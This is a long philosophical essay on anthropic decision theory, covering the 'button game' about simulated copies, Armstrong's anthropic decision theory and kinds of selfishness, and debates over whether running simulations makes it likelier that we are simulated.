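The players in the button game always press the same button, so a player could compare the two ways the whole game can go instead of two acts of her own. This is policy evaluation, and three related decision theories recommend forms of it. In timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her choice as the output of a piece of reasoning and considers what would happen if that reasoning produced a given output wherever anyone carries it out. In updateless decision theory (UDT), she looks for the best single plan covering every situation she might face. She evaluates plans using the probabilities she would have had before observing anything, and includes worlds in which she doesn't exist.

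These theories can differ when an agent learns something before she acts. In the button game, no player learns anything that the others don't, so she compares the same two results under all three theories: $10 for the original and $2 for each copy, or $9 for the original alone.

A player earning money for a charity can decide now, since $2,010 is more than $9 whoever she is. A selfish player can't, because the two results are lists of payoffs to different people and she has to know which payoffs matter to her. One commenter on *Simulation argument meets decision theory* tried to apply TDT and got stuck at this point, writing that applying it would first require an answer to "best outcome for whom?" *Treating anthropic selfish preferences as an extension of TDT*, the follow-up from January 2015, attempts to answer that question, starting from its contrast between charitable and selfish goals.

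The same commenter had previously handled problems about copies by distinguishing how likely you are to be a particular person, which falls as the number of copies rises, from how much you exist, which copying doesn't reduce. Confusing the two leads to mistakes such as playing Russian roulette because you will never experience having lost. The commenter's rule was to choose the strategy with the best results for whoever you think you are. In the button game, though, who you should think you are depends on the strategy, so there is no fixed person whose results you can compare across strategies.

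### Three ways to score a policy

There are at least three simple ways to turn each list of payoffs into a single number.

| What counts | Everyone presses "sim" | Everyone presses "not sim" | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original's payoff | 1 | 0.9 | "Sim" |
| The total payoff | 201 | 0.9 | "Sim" |
| The average payoff | 0.201 | 0.9 | "Not sim" |

Someone who accepts policy evaluation can therefore press either button. Another commenter proposed giving all the players the shared goal of maximizing the total payoff, and thought this might show TDT succeeding where causal decision theory fails. But a causal decision theorist with that goal also presses "sim", so it doesn't separate the two theories.

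Of the three, only the average favours "not sim", even though "sim" makes nobody worse off. The average falls under "sim" only because there are more people to count, so it is hard to defend as a view about what makes the world better. A selfish player has another reason to care about the average, because it equals her expected share if she is equally likely to be any of the players. But that reason depends on a self-locating credence, which policy evaluation doesn't supply.

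### Can identical agents have different utilities?

The commenter who called the original set-up contradictory had a definition in mind. A utility function, on this definition, assigns a number to each complete history of the world:

U(history) = a number

Two agents with the same function then rank all histories alike. But when everyone presses "sim" there is only one history, and the post gives it the value 1 for the original and 0.2 for each copy. The commenter concluded that pallas had defined utility over the wrong things, namely pairs of a history and a person:

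U(history, person) = a number

A supporter of the objection added that an agent's goals are part of the world. If no observation can distinguish two agents, they must behave identically, and it makes no sense to say their goals differ.

The simplest reply is to accept the pairs. All the players then have the same utility function, which assigns 1 to being the original after pressing "sim" and 0.2 to being a copy after pressing it. The commenter who put the reply this way disliked it but saw no obvious way to reject it. Ordinary selfish wishes do seem to work like this. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, imagines two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things despite sharing the same slogan. The creeds are no longer identical if we replace "my" with the name of each nationalist's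 country.

In the discussion, pallas defended the set-up by imagining a selfish person whose perfect copy appears 100 metres away. Each cares only about what happens in the region of space and time it occupies. We could call their preferences the same, because they have the same form, or different, because they concern different regions. In pallas's view, the wording doesn't affect the game, which requires only that the players behave alike.

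The dollar version answers the objection that the players have different desires, since they all want money for themselves. But "themselves" refers to a different person for each player, so a critic who allows only U(history) will still ask whose dollars make one history better than another.

Another objection was that a utility function should guide decisions, which it can't do if the agent can't know, even in principle, what value it assigns to her own situation. A defender answered that the agent can still calculate an expected payoff for each button. That calculation does guide a choice, though the defender conceded that it's an open question whether it corresponds "to something meaningful".

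I think that concession locates the dispute correctly.

The arithmetic is sound. The two sides disagree about whether "being the original" is an outcome that someone can want, in addition to everything that happens in the world. The reply also has a drawback, because a player who uses pairs needs probabilities for who she is. Even if she evaluates policies, she can't avoid the arguments about self-locating credence.

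### Replacing "I" with a name

Critics also objected that the pairs bring in identity twice, once when each agent gets her own goals and again inside those goals. A goal containing "I" works like a pointer, and copying the agent makes it point to someone else. An agent who wants to keep her goals from changing should therefore replace the pointer with a fixed value before anyone copies her.

Suppose that D wants only to be king of the universe and is about to step into a copying machine. If D's goal is "I am king", the copy, D2, will want D2 to be king. If D first changes the goal to "D is king", both will work to make D king. In the button game, the player would change her goal to "the original gets as much money as possible" before the computer copied her. She and all her copies would then press "sim", which is worth 1 by their shared goal, compared with 0.9 for "not sim".

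The reply was that D might wake up as D2, and would then have arranged for someone else to become king. A player already at the buttons has the same worry, because if she is a copy, adopting the new goal means she stops caring about her own $2.

Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who has a reason to change her goals before she is copied. After the copying, one of the two resulting people must choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other. If the egoist thinks she is equally likely to become either of them, she expects 0.5 units from the first option and 1 from the second, so she wants the chooser to pick the second. But the chooser will take the single unit if she is still an egoist. Before the copying, the egoist would therefore like to change her goals so that her successors care about each other. Naming one body as the beneficiary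 wouldn't help her, because she might wake up in the other one.

Wei Dai considers three ways of designing a selfish agent:

1. Her goals concern her own perceptions.
2. Her goals concern the world, and they contain a fixed and detailed description of her.
3. She starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation she stops caring about people who haven't made it.

Agents of the first and third kinds would want to redesign themselves. The second kind is stable, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter replied that a pointer is enough, just as a number stored on a computer can mark a position in one of its files. That number picks out the right data as long as it stays on that computer, but copying breaks this condition.

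An agent of the third kind could freeze her present values, or decide that the changes had been mistakes and go back to caring about everyone. Wei Dai doesn't settle which would be right. Players of this kind would all have made the same observations until the payout, so each would still care about all the players. That doesn't determine their choice, because they would press "sim" if they added up the payoffs and "not sim" if they averaged them.

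### Physical and psychological continuity

Whether D could wake up as D2 depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On a physical view, a later person is you if she has your body or is the same living organism as you. On a psychological view, she is you if she has inherited your memories, beliefs and character in the right way.

The commenter who compared "sim" to erasing evidence of global warming thought that the choice of button depends on this difference. If physical continuity matters, the woman who presses "sim" keeps her body and gets $10, and the simulated people are others who resemble her, so she should press it. If psychological continuity matters, a simulated person has as much claim to be her continuation as the woman who keeps her body. In that case, the commenter advised against pressing "sim", even if the woman and her simulated copies could each tell whether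 they were in the simulation.

This argument for "not sim" differs from the evidential one. An evidential decision theorist who knows she is the original presses "sim". Someone who thinks she will continue as all 1,001 people, and weights each future equally, refuses to press it even when she knows she is the original, because most of her futures are worth only $2.

The argument from psychological continuity to "not sim" depends on that equal weighting. If she instead added up what all her successors received, she would press "sim" for the $2,010. The advice also fits someone deciding beforehand better than it fits a player who may already be a copy. The copies remember walking up to the computer and then face the buttons themselves, so they continue the person who walked up to it, not the person who has pressed "sim".

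On a stricter psychological view, you survive only if you have exactly one successor. Pressing "sim" would then amount to dying, and no payoff to the copies could compensate a selfish player for it.

### Choosing without self-locating probabilities

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) is meant to find the right choice in problems about copies without first assigning probabilities to being each copy. Armstrong calls it the anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory. Part of the motive is that we can't infer an agent's decision theory or credences from its choices in these problems, because an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA.

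ADT uses only what both camps accept, such as the chance that a coin lands heads and the fact that identical copies choose alike. For identical agents, Armstrong derives their choices from three principles:

1. An agent can commit her future self to a decision, unless that self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences.
2. How a problem came about doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same.
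3. Agents should choose alike in two problems with the same set-up and the same possible joint decisions, if each agent gets the same utility from each joint decision in both.

Armstrong applies them to the Sleeping Beauty problem, with its one waking on heads and two on tails. At each waking, Beauty can pay £x for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. If she is working for a cause, or wants the largest total for all her wakings, the tails result counts twice. Before the experiment, she values the policy of buying at

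½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she commits herself to buying at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average, the value is

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she buys only below £1/2, as a halfer would. By the second principle, the same prices apply in the "incubator" version, where there is no earlier Beauty to make a commitment and a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails.

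For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong adds the *self-confirming linking*. A linking is a restriction on which joint decisions two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not, since agents who both believed it would still choose alike. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises her expected utility given that linking. Armstrong doesn't claim that ADT is ideal for non-identical agents, because they may disagree about how to divide the gains.

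### Why a selfish agent acts like an average utilitarian

The first principle is difficult to apply to selfish copies because each wants the gains for herself. Their preferences therefore differ, and an earlier agent can't bind them. Stuart_Armstrong (2011) avoids this problem with an axiom called "isomorphic decisions", which became the third principle, in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, a LessWrong post about a near-final version of the paper.

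A selfish Beauty who buys the coupon gets −x on heads and 1 − x on tails, and she doesn't care what the other copy gets on tails. An average utilitarian, who judges results by the average wellbeing of the people in them, assigns the same values, because on tails two people each gain 1 − x and so the average gain is 1 − x. The two cases have the same worlds, joint decisions and utilities, so by the axiom the selfish Beauty should also pay up to £1/2.

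A causal decision theorist can object that treating decisions as linked already relies on evidential reasoning. Armstrong answers that causal decision theorists, too, would want other agents and their own future copies to follow the principle, so selfish agents could regard it as a deal that benefits them all. This gives a selfish agent a reason to want everyone to comply, but it doesn't show why she should comply herself when breaking the deal would give her a higher payoff.

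The result seems to favour "not sim", which has the higher average payoff. However, Armstrong doesn't discuss the button game, and the third principle doesn't cover it. In Sleeping Beauty, both copies in the tails world get the same amount, so that amount is also the average. In the button game, "sim" gives the original 1 and each copy 0.2, but an average utilitarian in either position values the result at 0.201, so the selfish and average utilitarian utilities don't match for any player. We can make them match by replacing each selfish player's payoff with her expected payoff, but that requires a credence of 1/1001 in being the original, and ADT was meant to avoid such credences.

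In a variant of the game, the computer pools the money and gives every player an equal share. The third principle then applies, and the selfish players should press "not sim". But the original loses 0.699 by pressing "sim" in this variant, whereas she gains 0.1 by pressing it in the real game, so someone who presses "sim" in the real game can refuse to treat the two games as alike.

The average also depends on whose payoffs it includes. Armstrong notes that an average utilitarian who cares about many outsiders behaves almost like a total utilitarian, because two extra people barely change the size of the population. In the button game, four bystanders who receive nothing either way are enough to put "sim" ahead, with an average of 201/1005 = 0.2 against 0.9/5 = 0.18 for "not sim". With three bystanders, "not sim" is still ahead, at 0.225 against about 0.2002. A selfish player has no reason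 to include bystanders, so she resembles an average utilitarian only if the average includes only the people she might be.

### Manfred's and Wei Dai's objections

Two LessWrong users, Manfred and Wei Dai, disputed the treatment of selfishness in the comments on the 2011 post. Manfred began with a game for ten people in which a coin decides how many of them are "deciders". There is one on heads and nine on tails. In the selfish version, saying "yea" earns the decider $100 on heads and each decider $1,000 on tails, and saying "nay" earns each decider $700 either way. Manfred thought that selfish players and average utilitarians would value these policies differently. Stuart_Armstrong worked through the sums:

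| Policy | Selfish player | Average over all ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yea" | ½ × 0.1 × $100 + ½ × 0.9 × $1,000 = $455 | ½ × ($100 + 9 × $1,000)/10 = $455 |
| Always "nay" | ½ × 0.1 × $700 + ½ × 0.9 × $700 = $350 | ½ × ($700 + 9 × $700)/10 = $350 |

The values agree, and Manfred accepted that the selfish version contained a mistake. This game always has ten people, so it doesn't test what a selfish agent should do when the number of people varies.

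Manfred's next example, a stronger objection, puts the three possible Beauties in three separate worlds, one heads and two tails, for instance by tossing a second coin. The outcomes for a selfish agent look the same as before, but an average utilitarian now counts the two tails worlds separately and pays up to £2/3. The axiom as first stated would therefore let the same selfish agent match two average utilitarians who pay different prices. The post's strengthened axiom requires the same set-up, meaning the same possible worlds with the same number of people in each. This blocks the counterexample, but it also makes the number of people in a world matter to a selfish agent who cares about only one of them.

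Wei Dai asked what happens when a selfish agent learns where she is. In the incubator version, the machine puts the first person in Room 1 and, on tails, a second person in Room 2. Suppose the person in Room 1 can buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Before she knows her room, she values a policy of buying for $x in Room 1 at 1 − x on heads and −x/2 on tails. The tails value is −x/2 because she has an even chance of being in Room 2 and paying nothing. The sum is 1 − 3x/2, so she would agree to pay up to $2/3. Once she learns that she is in Room 1, the tails value becomes −x, so she will pay only up to $1/2.

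Stuart_Armstrong replied that the news changes her utility as well as her information, since she no longer cares about the person she might have been. She can keep to her earlier policy or break it and risk someone exploiting the change. The same change happens in the button game, where a selfish player who plans to press "not sim" for the sake of the average payoff will want to press "sim" as soon as she learns that she is the original.

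Wei Dai then offered a case without any copying. We take a hundred people off the street and toss a coin. We tell 99 of them how it landed and tell the remaining one the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" should presumably pay up to $0.99 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But a selfish agent who averages over the people she might be, here everyone who heard "heads", would pay only $0.50. If the ticket costs x dollars, those people gain an average of 1 − x if the coin landed heads and lose an average of x if it landed tails. Wei Dai concluded that such an agent would change her betting odds only on evidence that ruled out a whole world. In an infinite universe, where every observation happens somewhere, she would never change them.

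The reply was that an average over all hundred people gives the right price:

½ × (99(1 − x) − x)/100

This is positive whenever x is below 0.99. Wei Dai pointed out that the incubator case had used the narrower group. Stuart_Armstrong's preliminary answer was that anyone using the narrower group must also account for hearing "heads" being far more likely if the coin landed heads. The two then moved to a private chat, so the public exchange ends without an agreed rule for choosing the group. This is a serious gap for selfishness in general, but less serious for the button game, where the players have no evidence that distinguishes them and the natural group is all the players.

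### The two kinds of selfishness in the 2017 version

The 2011 analysis described one kind of selfish agent, who bets like a halfer, and Armstrong's 2017 paper describes two. By then, other LessWrong users had argued that a selfish person who is indifferent to worlds without her should bet like a thirder.

To separate the two kinds, Armstrong gives the possible people in the incubator version the names Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, the machine is equally likely to create either of them. On tails, it creates both. The utilities of buying the coupon, from Sleeping Beauty's side, are:

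| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The psychologically selfish agent regards whoever exists on heads as herself, since that person is exactly like her. Her expected utility is 1/2 − x, so she pays up to £1/2, like an average utilitarian. The physically selfish agent doesn't care what Snow White wins or loses. Her expected utility is 1/2 − 3x/4, half that of a total utilitarian, so she pays up to £2/3.

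In discussing the Presumptuous Philosopher, Armstrong still writes that a selfish philosopher bets at even odds on which universe is real, but after this change that holds only for psychological selfishness.

Armstrong thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because selfish agents who could redefine it would have a reason to. He also prefers to derive a concept of identity from what an agent values, instead of the reverse. On this view, both kinds of agent are selfish in the ordinary sense, since they agree in every case without copies. A LessWrong commenter objected that two early humans who agree that sparrows and crows are birds may disagree when they first see a penguin, and there may still be a best answer. Agreement about familiar cases therefore leaves open whether one extension of a concept is better than another.

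Armstrong's distinction can be carried over to the button game, though the paper doesn't do this. A psychologically selfish player goes by the average and presses "not sim". For a physically selfish player, imagine 1,001 possible people, each equally likely to be the original, and let C be the value that she gives to a world in which she doesn't exist. "Sim" is still worth about 0.201 to her, but

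V(not sim) = (0.9 + 1000 × C)/1001

If C is 0, "not sim" is worth only about 0.0009, and she presses "sim". "Not sim" is better only if C is above 0.2001, slightly more than a copy earns. In Sleeping Beauty, C makes no difference because the coin determines who exists, whether or not she buys a coupon. In the button game, C determines which button is better, but wanting as much money as possible doesn't determine what C should be.

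The calculation also requires the player to ignore the fact that she exists. Given that she exists, if she presses "not sim", she is the original and gets 0.9. She would have to take an updateless standpoint to count the thousand people who would then never have existed as people she might have been. Armstrong mentions a similar doubt about Sleeping Beauty, in a comparison with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. It is unclear whether people behind such a veil can also be ignorant of whether they exist.

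## Whether running simulations could make it likelier that we are simulated

The player in the button game knows how many copies "sim" creates and that every copy faces the same two buttons. Nobody knows anything comparable about the real world. Some writers have still applied the game's reasoning to humanity, which may one day have to decide whether to simulate people like us. One hoped that the decision could give us an afterlife, and another warned that it could end our world.

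### What the simulation argument concludes

Both ideas start from the simulation argument, which Bostrom published in 2003. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, summarises it as the claim that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with the technology to simulate whole populations of conscious people.
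2. Posthuman civilisations hardly ever run many simulations of their own history, which Bostrom calls ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

If the first two are false, most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we can't tell whether we are. A rule of indifference then leads to the third. Some object that we might be an early generation whose simulated successors don't exist yet. Bostrom replies that if everyone with experiences like ours guessed this, almost all would be wrong.

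The argument doesn't show which of the three propositions is true. Bostrom gives the third a "substantial probability" but tends not to put a number on it, partly because doing so could make the estimate look more precise than it is. Bostrom thinks we lack very strong evidence for or against any of the three, so we shouldn't treat any of them as negligible. Many readers find one of the propositions obvious but disagree about which, and Bostrom thinks many of these readers are overconfident.

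New evidence can shift our confidence from one proposition to another. If our civilisation came close to technological maturity with no great danger in sight, the first proposition would become less likely and the other two more likely. If people like us turned out to want to run ancestor simulations, the second would become less likely. Humanity's decisions are therefore evidence about whether we are simulated.

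### Building an afterlife

*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, a 2015 LessWrong post, proposes that humanity should exploit this by creating a great many simulated worlds like ours. New people would live ordinary lives in them without knowing they were simulated. When they died, they would move to another part of the same simulation for a very long and pleasant, though finite, afterlife with everyone who had died before them. The simulations wouldn't recreate anyone from our own past, which the poster doubted was possible. The aim would be for most people in a position like ours to have an afterlife ahead of them. We could then suspect that a civilisation "one level up" had done the same, and that we and our dead relatives were among the people it had simulated.

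The title mentions Calvin because Calvinists believe that God has already decided whom to save, yet they still go to church and follow the doctrine. The poster compared them to people who take one box in Newcomb's problem, since both act as though they could bring about an outcome that is already settled. People who take one box might feel that by building simulated heavens they were in some sense causing their own. A person who takes both boxes would reject this reasoning. But the poster argued that even she should become more confident of an afterlife, because she knows that many people take one box and that some of them would build simulations for this reason. In a survey the poster cited, 348 respondents with doctorates in philosophy favoured one box and 458 favoured two.

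To show how this confidence might grow, the poster imagined a reader who thinks she is 1 per cent likely to be simulated after learning of Bostrom's argument. Her credence rises to 4 per cent when many people start raising money for the project, to 20 per cent when the simulations are ready but not yet running, and to 50 per cent when someone turns them on. It reaches 95 per cent if 99 per cent of the simulated worlds run simulations of their own. The poster chose these numbers only for illustration.

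### Objections and replies

The main objection in the discussion was that our world is already either simulated or not. If it isn't, nothing we build can make it so, and if it is, we don't need to build anything. When the first replies didn't convince the critic, the poster recommended pallas's post about the button game.

One commenter replied that building simulations would be evidence that we are simulated, not a cause of it. It would suggest that societies like ours tend to build them, and if they do, we are more likely to be living in one. The commenter thought this evidence would be very weak. It also gives a causal decision theorist no reason to build them, since she would only learn about her situation, not improve it.

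Another commenter made the stronger claim that by deciding to create simulations, we change how many of the people in our position are simulated, because all our copies make the same decisions and we don't know which copy we are. The critic answered that the copies would be imperfect reconstructions, so the originals might decide differently. The commenter replied that copies and originals could differ in small ways, such as which word to use, as long as they agreed on whether to support the project. If they did agree, the situation would be much like the button game. But the original proposal was to simulate new people, not copies of anyone, so their decisions might resemble ours only as loosely as one voter's resemble another's.

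The critic also asked how anyone could know what "societies like ours" tend to do when we have observed only one. The poster compared this to guessing whether an isolated island people practises cannibalism, which we can do by looking at other peoples. The critic pointed out that we know of many peoples but only one intelligent species. Future enthusiasm for simulations also does not show that anyone has already run them.

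Someone else objected that if simulated heavens were common, we should expect to be in one by now. For example, if each simulated person lived for 80 years and then spent 80,000 years in heaven, only about one in a thousand of their years would resemble ours. The better the promised afterlife, the more surprising it is that we aren't already in it, at least if we should reason as though we were at a random point in a simulated person's existence.

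One commenter raised the ethical concern that if many people wanted to build heavens, some would want to build hells. The poster replied that this was a reason to forbid hells and to create as many good simulations as possible, "like pouring white marbles into the urn" to reduce the odds of drawing a black one. Adding good simulations would improve the builders' own prospects, but it wouldn't help anyone in a hell, because it wouldn't remove any hells.

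Another commenter asked why people with the power to resurrect the dead in a simulation would put them back in the same unsatisfactory world. The question is also a problem for the poster's version, which depends on giving people an ordinary life first. Someone who had lived in heaven from the start would know that her situation differed from ours, so her existence wouldn't suggest that we would have an afterlife. The builders would therefore have to create people who suffered illness and bereavement, partly to make themselves more hopeful. The poster thought that these people could have much better lives overall than children born on Earth, but also listed antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, among the reasons why a civilisation might refuse, and didn't try to answer it.

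### The risk of being switched off

Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that creating ancestor simulations might cause our simulators to shut us down. Any computation inside a simulation ultimately runs on the simulators' computer. If simulated people ran simulations, whose inhabitants ran more, the demand on that computer could grow without limit. Programmers today usually terminate such programs. The simulators could instead change our psychology or our laws of physics so that we never built the technology, but this might spoil their research. Historians studying what caused the First World War, for instance, would need simulated people who behaved like real ones.

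Greene quotes Bostrom's 2006 remark that being about to switch on our own ancestor simulations would be very strong evidence against the first two propositions. Our reason to think that we are simulated would then be strongest just when we were about to switch them on, which might get us terminated.

To study the decision, Greene imagines a computer scientist called Margaret, who writes a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life with small variations. From the inside, they are indistinguishable from reality. To stop the simulations from multiplying, the program terminates any in which the simulated Margaret runs the program herself. Margaret has now finished it and would love to see the results, but she may be one of the simulated Margarets. Greene gives the outcomes these values:

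| | Margaret is in the base world | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She doesn't run it | 0 | 0 |

The base world is the one that nobody is simulating. If there are a million simulations and every Margaret chooses alike, a Margaret who runs the program has about a one-in-a-million chance of being in the base world. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), running it is therefore worth almost exactly −1, so she shouldn't run it.

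CDT's recommendation is less clear here than in the button game, where "sim" pays more for everyone. Running the program is better for Margaret if she is in the base world and worse if she is simulated. If q is her credence that she is simulated, running it is worth 1 − 2q, so she should run it only if q is below 1/2. But predicting either choice gives her a reason to make the other, as in the variant of the button game where copies earn more from "not sim". Greene notes that some causal theorists, such as Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, would say that CDT recommends neither option. Greene regards running the program as intuitively irrational.

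The warning depends on EDT to the extent that it relies on our decision to create simulations as evidence that we are in one. But a causal theorist might also refuse if termination were bad enough. Suppose termination is worth −999 instead of −1. Margaret should then run the program only if her credence that she is simulated is below one in a thousand. If her credence were already higher for other reasons, she would refuse even without treating her own choice as evidence. Greene similarly argues that scientists shouldn't run real experiments unless they are exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. If physicists had found a 1 per cent chance, or perhaps even a 0.001 per cent chance, that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, only extreme rewards could have justified continuing the research.

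Greene's argument also gives Margaret a reason to think she isn't simulated. If she expects to refuse, and her reasons would be just as good in the base world, she can infer that the Margaret there refuses too and that no simulations exist. Similarly, if civilisations tend to avoid creating ancestor simulations because of the risk, we are probably not in one.

The 2015 proposal relies on the same link between creating simulations and being in one, but treats being simulated as desirable. If termination led to a paradise that Margaret valued at more than 0, she would do better to run the program whether she was simulated or not. Greene considers whether our simulators might upload us to such a place, and compares this idea to speculative theology.

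Bostrom suggests that simulators could also limit how much computing power a simulated civilisation uses, or could end the simulation soon after it began to use too much, possibly without ending the lives of the people in it. Unless the base world allows infinite computation, most civilisations might then be simulated without running genuine simulations of their own.

### Would finding simulations raise the odds?

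If most simulated civilisations never run simulations, a civilisation that does run them may be less likely to be simulated. Thomas uses this point against Bostrom and Greene, who both claim that we should become confident that we are simulated if we find many simulations or are about to start them.

Thomas doesn't deny that we may well be simulated, and in fact offers a new argument that we probably are. It begins by supposing that we are *not* simulated, so that what we observe is a guide to the base world. On that supposition, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody ever simulates people like us and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then

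0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

If the possibility that we are unsimulated and simulations exist has a weight of 1, then the possibility that we are unsimulated and no simulations exist has a weight of 9, and the possibility that we are simulated has a weight of 100. The odds that we are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, even though we started by thinking that simulations would probably never exist.

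It may seem to follow that finding a secret laboratory with quadrillions of simulated worlds would raise the odds further, since it would raise the expected ratio. But the discovery would also be evidence about which kind of people we are. The rule for updating odds is

new odds = old odds × P(finding, if simulated) / P(finding, if unsimulated)

The odds rise only if simulated people are more likely than unsimulated people to make such a finding. Thomas gives an example in which this condition could easily fail. People in the base world run 100 simulated worlds, people in each of those run 100 more, and the process stops there.

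| Level | Number of worlds | Worlds that run simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Base world | 1 | 1 |
| First level of simulations | 100 | 100 |
| Second level of simulations | 10,000 | 0 |

Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 (99 per cent) contain no simulations. Suppose that someone knows this and that the worlds have equal populations. Before she looks around, the odds that she is simulated are 10,100 to 1. If she then finds that her own world runs simulations, she must be in the base world or one of the 100 worlds on the first level, so the odds fall to 100 to 1. The discovery makes it less likely that she is simulated, though she probably still is.

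Someone who wasn't sure that simulations existed would also learn that they do. Suppose she had given equal weight to this arrangement and to a single world without simulations. After the discovery, her odds of being simulated are 100 to 1. That is a rise from about even if she uses SSA, but a fall from about 5,050 to 1 if she uses SIA. So Thomas is right that the discovery needn't make us more confident of being simulated, but it can under some assumptions.

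The effect also depends on what we have actually discovered. A visitor to the laboratory might see only bleeping computers and be unable to tell whether there were people inside. If people in all 10,101 worlds saw such a laboratory, seeing one would not change the odds that we are simulated. Thomas sees no reason why simulated people should be much more likely than unsimulated people to see one.

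This difficulty would largely disappear if nearly all simulated worlds ran genuine simulations of their own. The 2015 poster gave the highest credence, 95 per cent, on that condition. But a computer in the base world would have to support all of these simulations, and Greene and Bostrom doubt that one could.

### Why the button game is different

Thomas makes a possible exception for simulations that contain people whose experiences exactly duplicate those of the person who finds the simulations, as in the Dr. Evil case. The button game involves such simulations. A copy's button doesn't start any simulations, so she lives in a world without them, like the people on the second level of Thomas's example. But she can't tell, because her button looks as if it works, and pressing it seems the same to her as it does to the original.

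The players can therefore infer from pressing "sim" that they are probably copies. Every copy presses "sim", while an original might press either button, so a copy is more likely to press "sim" than an original is, as Thomas's rule requires. If the copies' buttons were visibly disconnected, a player whose button worked would know that she was the original, and she could press "sim" and take the $10.

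Margaret is in much the same position as the player until she chooses, because the simulated Margarets who finish the program face a decision that looks the same to them. But if she runs the program and survives to read the results, she knows that she is in the base world.

Whether humanity would be in this position depends on what any simulators of ours allow. If they shut down simulated civilisations only once those civilisations were ready to start their own simulations, many simulated people would be about to press the button, so getting that far would not suggest that we were unsimulated. But if the simulators intervened much earlier, for example by limiting computing power, getting that far would suggest that we were in the base world. Ancestor simulations would also probably contain people who only resembled us. The less closely their choices matched ours, the less we could learn about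 our own situation from what we decided.

### Adam, Eve and the gamma-ray bursts

In Bostrom's stories about Adam and Eve, a decision about having descendants seems to influence unrelated events. For example, if Adam resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer appears, SSA gives him reason to expect the deer. In another story, the couple want to sleep together but fear that Eve will become pregnant, since a child would lead to their expulsion from Eden and to billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry, because if Eve had a child, they would be the first two of billions of people, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. Under SSA, with everyone who will ever live counted as an observer, the risk of pregnancy falls from its ordinary value of about one half to less than one in a billion.

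Bostrom also describes a version that humanity might conceivably try. In 2100, astronomers warn a powerful and stable world government, UN++, that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Each has a 90 per cent chance of happening. The government resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever live by some large factor. If the factor is large enough, people who accept SSA can then be confident that the bursts won't happen.

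Bostrom replies that Adam can rightly think a deer will probably come if he forms the resolution. But it doesn't follow that, on a morning when he didn't form it, a deer would have come if he had, because the resolution has no effect on where the deer are. Similarly, in the afterlife proposal, someone can believe that if we build heavens, we are probably already in a simulation that has one, without believing that we would have been in one if we had decided to build them.

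Bostrom says decision theories that don't require a causal link would recommend the government's plan if the bursts were harmful enough. On CDT, the plan is misguided if a long run of missing bursts would be a coincidence. But if such a run would be evidence of real causal power, the government should adopt the plan if it expects to adopt it, and not otherwise. Margaret, by contrast, has a reason to do the opposite of what she predicts she will do.

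Adam and the government know who they are and are surprised at how early they come in human history, whereas the player in the button game doesn't know whether she is the original or a copy.

One reader of the 2015 proposal described a case that looks like Adam's trick but works like the button game. The reader imagines being fired the next day unless a quantum event with a probability of one in a thousand occurs. To prevent this, the reader plans to create millions of simulations of a person in exactly the reader's present state, and to make the event occur in all of them. With a million simulations, the reader can be more than 99.9999 per cent confident of keeping the job, and an outside observer would agree that nearly everyone with those memories will keep it. But the original still has a 99.9 per cent chance of being fired.
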